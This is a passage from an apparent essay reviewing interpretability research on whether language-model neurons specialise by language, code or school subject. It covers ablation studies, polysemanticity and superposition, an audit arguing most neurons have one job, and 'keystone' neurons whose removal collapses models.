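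The study better supports a narrower claim, that specialisation doesn't always require pressure to save energy. Active neurons use energy, so a brain can save energy by using only a few specialised neurons for each task, and some neuroscientists think this is why brains are modular. Nothing in a language model's training objective penalises active neurons, yet the models still became partly specialised. Pressure to save energy might still have shaped the human brains that produced the training text.

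Han and colleagues favour another explanation, interference. Predicting the end of a detective story may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once. If the same neurons handled all three, their signals could get mixed up, and learning more about one could damage what the model knew about another. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Li and Li argue that interference can't be the source of the pattern, because part of it exists before training. But their evidence is mostly about why two very similar tasks share neurons, and does little to explain why different kinds of reasoning use different neurons.

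The models also resemble the brain only in which tasks share neurons. Each brain network occupies particular regions, while the models' neurons for different kinds of reasoning are mixed together in the same layers. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* compares models with brains in another way and concludes that the models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems but partly resemble the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals.

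The map of the human brain is also still changing. In *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, Trafton (2026) reports on scans of more than 700 people that revealed 17 more regions involved in understanding language, all outside the network researchers usually study. A stronger test of the general claim would use a system that learned about objects and other agents without human text, for example from video or by acting in a simulated world.

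## Human languages, code and school subjects compared

Han and colleagues studied 46 tasks, mostly in English. Chinese and Spanish texts differ from each other far more than those tasks do, so if a model has separable groups of neurons for anything, it should have them for languages.

### Neurons that prefer a language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for these groups by how often each neuron is active. They ran LLaMA-2 and other models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron was above zero. They then rescaled each neuron's shares to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

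entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the rescaled share for language k. The entropy is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. Four invented neurons show how this works.

| Neuron | Active in Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
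| A | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.84 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| D | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.40 |

Neuron A is specific to Chinese, while neuron B can count as both a Chinese and a Japanese neuron. Neuron D has the same entropy as A but is active too rarely to qualify as language-specific. In LLaMA-2, about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share some characters.

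They then set the neurons for one language to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. These are some of the scores for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
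| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were removed, but French and Spanish were hard to separate. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50.

The model may have lost the ability to write a language more than the ability to understand it. Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, it responded to a question about climbing Everest with an answer that was still about Everest, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English.

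### Preferring a language and needing a neuron

Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that a neuron can respond more strongly to a language without being necessary for the model's performance in that language. They write that earlier work typically lacked direct tests of this, which gives too little credit to Tang and colleagues' removal experiments. Le and Li's own removal experiments are stronger evidence for their objection, since zeroing neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' method in LLaMA-2 7B barely changed the scores on multiple-choice exams.

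Le and Li choose neurons by relevance instead. They start from the model's score for an output and divide it among the units that produced it, working backwards layer by layer and keeping the total constant. A neuron's relevance is the amount it receives. They then look for neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis in the target language and a low one in others:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

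R is the neuron's relevance for one text, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over many texts. A high value means the neuron matters a great deal for a few texts and little for most. This only identifies candidates, which are then tested by removing them and seeing what changes. Here are some of the exam scores, in percent.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
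| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese, chosen by activity | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by relevance | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons chosen by relevance are necessary for Vietnamese but not very specific to it. Removing them eliminated the model's advantage over guessing (25%) in Vietnamese, along with about half of that advantage in English and two thirds in Chinese. Removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did. Removing the English set lowered the scores in all three languages by 7 to 11 points.

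The study's best evidence for language-specific neurons comes from the chat version of the model. Le and Li removed the same set of Vietnamese neurons from it, without selecting them again. The Vietnamese score fell by 12.0 points, while English fell by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2.

The two groups also tested different abilities. An exam answer is a single letter, so a model could pass a Chinese exam without being able to write Chinese. That can't be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also graded written answers and found little effect from the neurons chosen by activity. But they used the 7-billion-parameter model, while Tang and colleagues' written answers came from the 70-billion-parameter one. The neuron sets may be too small to matter much in the smaller model, for which Tang and colleagues list only about 600 Chinese neurons, or 0.17% of the total.

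### Each neuron's share of activity

Armstrong and colleagues removed much larger sets, and they ran the same procedure on languages and on school subjects. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral 7B. For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over all the tokens in a domain and divided by the total for the four domains:

share for domain d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

M_d is the average size of a neuron's activation in domain d. A neuron equally active in all four domains has a 25% share in each. Armstrong and colleagues left out the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing them damages performance in every domain.

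No neuron had a share above 60% for a school subject, while 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons did for English, code, Spanish or Chinese. In every model, at least 99% of neurons were well below that threshold, with no subject share above 38.8%.

In each ablation, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one domain, about 9,200 neurons in Mistral. The four sets together contain about 8% of the neurons, but at most 1.14% of all neurons reach the 60% threshold, so at least six in seven of the removed neurons fall short of it.

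They measured the damage by the increase in negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An increase of 1 means that p has typically fallen by a factor of 2.7. They subtracted from each increase the increase caused by removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each set of neurons removed and a column for each domain tested. The diagonal shows the damage to each domain when its own neurons are removed.

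| Model | Average damage to own domain | Average damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

In Mistral, deleting a domain's neurons typically made the correct token in that domain 29 times less probable, and the other domains did no worse than after a random deletion. The negative values mean that random deletions did slightly more harm. Deleting the Chinese neurons from Mistral raised the figure for Chinese by 8.58 and for English by 0.013.

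Armstrong and colleagues also report the ratio between the two kinds of damage, which reaches 595 to 1. I wouldn't compare models on it.

 The damage to other domains is so close to zero that a tiny change in it moves the ratio a long way.

The low damage to other domains follows partly from how the neurons were chosen. A neuron that is nearly inactive on English text contributes almost nothing there, so setting it to zero can't change much. The high damage to a neuron's own domain is more informative, because active neurons can be unnecessary. Here, choosing neurons by activity did find ones that the model needs, at least for predicting text. Nobody has tested these pruned models on multiple-choice questions in Chinese, which would show whether they can still read the language.

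The paper's introduction and results give different figures for how concentrated this dependence is. According to the introduction, removing 2% of the neurons does about 94% of the maximum damage. In the results section, the average is 72%, and the only figure above 90% is for Chinese in Mistral.

Damage to a model's own domains was greater in the larger models. Size may not be the reason, because there were only three models, each from a different company.

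### School subjects

The models' activations clearly contain information about a question's subject. Armstrong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the subject from these activations, and it was correct more than 85% of the time.

A probe can do this without any specialised neurons, because it adds up weak signals from many neurons. Suppose a neuron's average activation differs between two subjects by 0.3 standard deviations. A guess based on that neuron alone would be right about 56% of the time, rising to 93% with 100 such neurons that vary independently.

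The results for school subjects show some specialisation, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices as flat. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 more than removing random neurons did, depending on the model. For other subjects, the figure was 0.031 to 0.076. These are presumably fractions, which would make the differences 12 to 18 percentage points for the same subject and 3 to 8 for others.

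They also state that the damage to a subject from removing its own neurons was never more than 2.4 times the damage to other subjects. This is inconsistent with the ranges. One model had an average of 0.031 for other subjects, and no model had less than 0.121 for its own, so the ratio in that model must be at least 3.9. Whichever is correct, subjects differ greatly from languages, but subject neurons still matter more to their own subject than to others. This fits the earlier pruning of Mistral by text source, where removing neurons for medical papers lowered the medical exam score.

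Removing the neurons for elementary science hurt performance in every subject. This result is harder to interpret because the category differs from the other three in source as well as subject. Its questions came from two general science tests, while the others came from MMLU.

The 60% threshold is also harder for a subject neuron to reach, because most words in a biology question are ordinary English, while every token of a Chinese text is Chinese. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on anatomical terms and 0.05 on everything else. If anatomical terms make up 5% of the tokens in biomedical questions and never occur in the other subjects, its average is 0.1475 for biomedicine and 0.05 for each of the others. Its biomedical share is about 50%, so it fails even though it responds strongly only to anatomy. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on every Chinese token and 0.05 elsewhere has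 a share of 93%. Averaging only over technical terms would make the comparison fairer.

### Low overlap by construction

The neuron sets for different languages had Jaccard overlaps of at most 0.0029, which Armstrong and colleagues present as a sign of separate modules. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.010, so the language sets share fewer neurons than expected by chance.

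The selection rule explains most of this. A neuron's four shares add up to 100%, so a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 in both languages and zero in English and code gets 50% for each language, the highest share that two domains can both have. If it also has an activation of 1.0 in English and in code, its Spanish and Chinese shares fall to 33%. A neuron that is active in more domains is therefore less likely to appear in any set.

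The subject sets confirm that a tiny overlap isn't evidence of modules, since overlap is tiny with or without them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that subjects have no modules, yet five of the six pairs of subjects have overlaps of 0.0015 or less. Only the sixth pair, biomedicine and elementary science, exceeds chance, at 0.0115 to 0.0162.

The entropy criterion allows a neuron to belong to two languages, so Tang and colleagues could find that Chinese and Japanese share a quarter of their neurons. Armstrong and colleagues' rule would probably have excluded many of those shared neurons from both sets.

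Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, show how much such rules can matter. They used gradients to find the neurons behind Llama-2-7B's answers to individual questions, which covered six school subjects and, in a separate set, facts in six languages. They then zeroed each question's neurons and compared how much the probability of the right answer changed for that question and for unrelated ones.

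| Neurons used | Ratio, school subjects | Ratio, languages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated effect | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Same, favouring neurons found for few questions | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Same, also dropping the most common neurons | 5.6 | 36.0 |

In the first row, the neurons selected for a school question mattered almost as much for unrelated questions. Most of the specificity in the last row comes from discarding shared neurons. Languages still have the higher ratio in every row, so the difference between languages and subjects holds across these methods. The ratios don't show that there are neurons for a whole subject, because Chen and colleagues selected neurons for one question at a time, and a neuron that mattered only for that question would also raise the ratio.

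### Code neurons and maths

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their pruned models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems in English. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
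| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Models scored 16 to 24 points lower with the code neurons removed than with random neurons removed. The test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. That is small enough to trust the overall effect but too large to trust its exact size. In Qwen, removing random neurons seemed to improve the score, so the loss from removing code neurons is 17 points relative to random removal but 12 relative to the intact model.

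The smaller differences are mostly noise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that removing Chinese neurons hurts maths more in models that learned more maths from Chinese text. Compared with removing random neurons, removing Chinese neurons led Mistral to answer one more maths question correctly, Qwen two fewer and Llama 15 fewer. Nobody measured how much Chinese maths was in each model's training data. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on the most, so it should have lost the most if this explanation were right.

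One possible reason word problems need code neurons is that these neurons respond to digits, equals signs and brackets. Such symbols are far rarer in the other three domains, which were English encyclopedia articles and translated sentences in Spanish and Chinese. A neuron that handles numbers would then look like a code neuron because no domain contained maths. Adding mathematical text as a fifth domain would show how many code neurons are really maths neurons.

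*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that in Llama-3-8B, removing the later-layer neurons shared by symbolic sums, Python code and word problems damaged arithmetic in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

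That figure shows that these neurons represent answers similarly across formats, but not that the model calculates them in the same way. The researchers copied activations at the last token, in layers where a probe can already read the answer, so they may have been copying the answer itself. The sums also took one step each, while GSM8K problems take several.

Shared neurons don't imply that learning to code makes a model better at maths. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models trained on a fixed amount of text scored an average of 14.38% lower on maths benchmarks when that text included code, because the code took the place of other text.

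### Separate tokens as an explanation

Armstrong and colleagues argue that modules form "where and only where" the training text was already divided at the level of tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so learning from Chinese changes weights that English hardly uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their words, so learning from either changes many of the same weights. The study doesn't test this explanation because it examines models only after training.

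The best support comes from comparing the same language in two scripts. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, transliterated Hindi and other languages into the Latin alphabet and selected language neurons by entropy for each version. The meaning and grammar stayed the same, but the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of neurons was typically below 0.3. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which keeps the tokens but breaks the grammar, changed the sets much less. After shuffling, the overlap with the original set was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

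An overlap of 0.3 is substantial, since two sets of equal size would share 46% of their neurons. A shared alphabet alone doesn't produce this overlap, because Hindi written in Latin letters shared almost no language neurons with English. Verma and colleagues rule out the explanation that the models didn't understand the transliterated text, because the larger ones could translate it reasonably well.

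Shared tokens explain the results for programming languages less well. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that removing C++ neurons from Llama-3.1-8B cut its performance on Java, which has similar syntax, by 35.8%. But removing Python neurons cut its performance on JavaScript by 77.6%, although those two languages look less alike. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing Python neurons barely affected performance on JavaScript. If shared tokens were the whole explanation, the results for the two models should be more similar.

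Separate tokens don't always lead to separate processing either. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. When the text was split evenly between the copies, the model seemed to learn English twice, and it did slightly worse than a model trained on only one of the halves. To test whether the copies used the weights in the same way, the researchers compared the gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights) for matching sentences. The similarity was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical directions.

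When 90% of the text was in one copy and 10% in the other, the similarity rose to 0.53. The model also did as well on the rarer copy as it would have if trained on twice as much text in that copy and nothing else. The tokens were just as separate as before, so the balance of the training text must matter too. Schäfer and colleagues found the effect of balance much less clear with real languages. Tang and colleagues still found Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

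Two other findings count against the "only where" half of the claim. Li and Li trained a model on six versions of its training text, and in each, about 40% of the overlap between tasks was in the first layer, which suggests that the architecture shapes part of the pattern. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which all the tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts. Groups of experts for particular subjects emerge without document labels, even though the subjects share most of their vocabulary, so the training method can evidently create divisions that don't come from the tokens.

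Researchers could adapt Schäfer and colleagues' design to test directly whether separate tokens are enough to create a module. They would train two models on the same English text, but in one of them give all the biology documents their own copy of the vocabulary. If separate tokens are enough, that model should develop biology neurons that can be removed without harming performance on physics, and the other should not. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of biology text would show how much the result depends on the balance of subjects.

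## Whether a single neuron has a single job

If individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, the overlap between two tasks' neurons is a poor guide to whether the tasks share any computation. Suppose one neuron responds to both Python loops and the names of medieval kings. It would appear in the sets for code and history and raise their overlap, even though the two concepts are unrelated. Deleting it to remove coding ability would also hurt the model's performance on history. With enough neurons like this, no choice of neurons could separate the two skills.

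### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (cited in Anthropic, 2023).

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity. In superposition, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of activations for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and three other combinations represent the remaining concepts. The first neuron is active for both dogs and apples, so it has no single meaning. The network can occasionally confuse concepts, because if "dog" and "heart" are present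 together, their combined activations might look like "apple".

A network will rarely confuse two concepts that share a neuron if they seldom occur together. A network short of neurons would therefore lose least by putting concepts from unrelated tasks in the same neurons. This would make it hardest to delete one task and keep the other.

Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In the earlier example, the sum of two neurons serves physics and their difference serves social reasoning. Both neurons therefore respond to both subjects, even though there are enough neurons for each subject to have its own.

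Many researchers concluded that before they could study neurons, they had to separate the meanings mixed in each one. They trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, each ideally with one meaning. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) still described many neurons as polysemantic and criticised earlier methods for giving each a single description. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions of a model's behaviour based on MLP neurons were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders. If neurons were thorough mixtures, these descriptions should need far more neurons than features.

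### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argued that most neurons have one understandable job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to write some of the papers that made polysemanticity the standard view. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

- Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
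- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron in a gated layer has two. A neuron whose activation was positive on text about sailing and negative on text about tax law would count as two poles with one job each. The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job therefore doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have a different job for each sign. Pruning can't separate the two poles, because deleting a neuron removes both.

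The figure also depends on how the auditors judged weak activations and what they counted as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the weaker responses as related to the main job. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The automated tool also made errors in the other direction. It listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detects that "boat" comes next.

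In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and found only 1.7% of its neurons interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since estimated that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Because both figures are for the same model, most of the rise from 1.7% to 90% seems to come from better tools and different criteria.

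Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron starts detecting related things during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation the other way.

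His best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, they should instead have mixed more unrelated concepts, because the smaller versions had fewer neurons to use. If smaller language models also have broader neurons, this could help explain why Pochinkov found skills easier to separate in larger ones, since a neuron with a broader job is likely to serve more tasks.

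### Objections and a technical follow-up

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. If the definition is loose enough, almost any set of inputs has something in common, so the 90% figure would partly measure the inventiveness of the person describing the neurons.

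The V-shape neuron is a problem for modularity whether it has one job or two. It responds to both cats and cars, so deleting it to stop the model from recognizing cats could also harm its recognition of cars.

Nanda also worries that an explanation of a neuron may be incomplete. As Hindustan Times puts it, a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when another neuron is also active. Knowing each neuron's main job would not reveal these combinations.

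In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They then group the activations into "modes" with similar connections, relying less on whether texts look alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

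Written descriptions of neurons let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A description that mentions only "Colorado" could do well even if the neuron also responds to Utah. Comparing passages about Colorado with passages about other American states would better test whether the description is precise.

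### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can also have one job in the sense that it always pushes the model along the same line, because its activation multiplies the same column of W₂ whatever makes it active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

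This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it describes what neurons add to the output, while the audit mostly looked at what activates them. It is also a share of sampled cases, whereas the audit estimated a share of poles.

A neuron that contributes only one concept can still be used for unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic, although its contribution is the same each time.

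Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools might make the model worse at naming the Gospel's author. The neuron would also add to the overlap between cybersecurity and religion, although the two tasks share only a word in the answer. In Li and Li's experiments with artificial sentences, changing the answer word replaced most of the neurons they had selected, which suggests that this kind of sharing could be common.

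Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A neuron can therefore have a single job even if it shares that job with many others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

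### One job, several tasks

A neuron can have a clear job without belonging to one task. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 while a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. Code has many brackets, mathematics has quite a lot, and prose has a few, so the neuron would look more specialised for code if code were compared with prose than if it were compared with mathematics.

| Kind of text | Mean activation | Share of activity without maths | Share with maths |
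|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.30 | 71% | 48% |
| Maths | 0.20 | – | 32% |
| English prose | 0.04 | 10% | 6% |
| Spanish prose | 0.04 | 10% | 6% |
| Chinese prose | 0.04 | 10% | 6% |

This neuron would easily pass the 60% threshold and count as a code neuron with Armstrong and colleagues' four domains, but it would fail if maths were added as a fifth. Selective pruning for code would rank it highly because it is 7.5 times as active on code as on prose. Deleting it, however, might leave the model unable to close a bracket in an equation.

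A neuron can have more than one meaning and still serve a single task. For example, a neuron that responds to Python's "import" and to JavaScript's semicolons has two jobs, but both belong to programming, so deleting it would harm little else. Whether a skill can be removed depends on whether its neurons serve only that task, not on whether each neuron has a single meaning.

Models also use many neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP neurons each of 23 models had to keep on each token to prevent its prediction loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The top 0.1% of neurons for a task in the largest model would be only about 1,300, so most of the neurons needed for any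 token lie outside that set. Many of them probably do general work that other tasks also need, such as tracking grammar or position.

### Keystone neurons

At the far end of this range are neurons that nearly every task depends on. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, call them keystone neurons. They use "neuron" more broadly than the other studies of MLP layers do. Their count includes channels in the attention blocks, and they read each activation before the activation function. They find keystone neurons in three steps:

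1. They give the model four prompts, which test general knowledge, maths, coding and several languages, and average the size of each neuron's activation over the response.
2. Within each block of each layer, they list the most active neurons for each prompt and keep those that appear on all four lists.
3. They set the highest-ranked of these to zero, trying larger and larger sets until the model's performance collapses.

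The search looks for a set of neurons whose removal ruins the model, so the collapse is unsurprising. The main finding is how small this set is. Llama-3.1-8B has 30 keystone neurons out of 1,245,184, and in most models they make up less than 0.2% of all neurons. Repeating the search with different prompts mostly found the same neurons, with average Jaccard overlaps between 74% and 97%.

The table compares removing keystone neurons with removing the same number of random ones. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the MMLU exam, then perplexity on web text.

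| Model | Keystone neurons | Intact | Without keystone neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 71.3 / 11.8 | 0 / 522 | 70.6 / 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 82.1 / 15.7 | 0 / 19.5 | 82.4 / 17.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 96 | 38.7 / 297 | 0 / 50,938 | 37.3 / 255 |

Scores on tests of maths, coding and several languages also fell to zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models lost all their capabilities, but the Qwen3-8B result suggests a narrower loss. That model's perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Random guessing would score far above zero on MMLU, so the model's score of zero probably means that it no longer gave answers in a usable form. It may have kept knowledge that the test could not measure.

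In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, holding each keystone neuron at its average activation did as much damage as setting it to zero, so the zero value isn't the only cause. This is surprising because these neurons' activations vary little relative to their average. But the activations are large, so even a small proportional change could be a big change for later layers.

Keystone neurons, which every task depends on, may explain why Llama 2 collapsed when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned only 1% of its neurons. They would also make the damage from an ablation look general, because removing a task's set of neurons would harm every task if the set included a few keystone neurons, even if all the others were specific to that task.

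### Their effect on overlap

A method that lists the most active neurons for each task will put the keystone neurons in every list. Suppose a model the size of Mistral 7B has 30 MLP neurons that appear in every task's list, and the other neurons in each list are random.

| Share of neurons in each set | Jaccard overlap by chance | With 30 neurons in every set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.4% |
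| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Thirty neurons raise the overlap between the smallest sets to almost 70 times chance, although the tasks share nothing specific. These neurons barely affect the overlap between the largest sets. But if 0.2% of the model's neurons were in every set, even sets containing 1% of its neurons would have an overlap of about 11%.

Neurons that appear in every task's set also hide differences between pairs of tasks. Suppose two related tasks share 60 ordinary neurons and two unrelated tasks share 5, a ratio of 12. Adding the same 30 neurons to every set raises the counts to 90 and 35, and the ratio falls to about 2.6.

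How much this affects a study depends on how it selects neurons. Selective pruning usually skips neurons that are equally active on target and baseline data. Armstrong and colleagues also excluded the most active neurons before measuring selectivity. Attribution patching leaves out a neuron whose activation is the same for both prompts, however large that activation is. But a keystone neuron can still be selected if its activation differs slightly between the prompts and the gradient is steep. Some of the overlap Han and colleagues found between domains could therefore come from such neurons.

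To test whether unrelated tasks overlap only because of keystone neurons, which the whole model needs, one can identify those neurons separately, remove them from every set, and calculate the overlaps again. If related tasks still share many neurons and unrelated tasks no longer do, the original overlap between unrelated tasks came from keystone neurons. This is a better check than using an untrained copy of the model, which wouldn't correct for keystone neurons because they mostly form during training.
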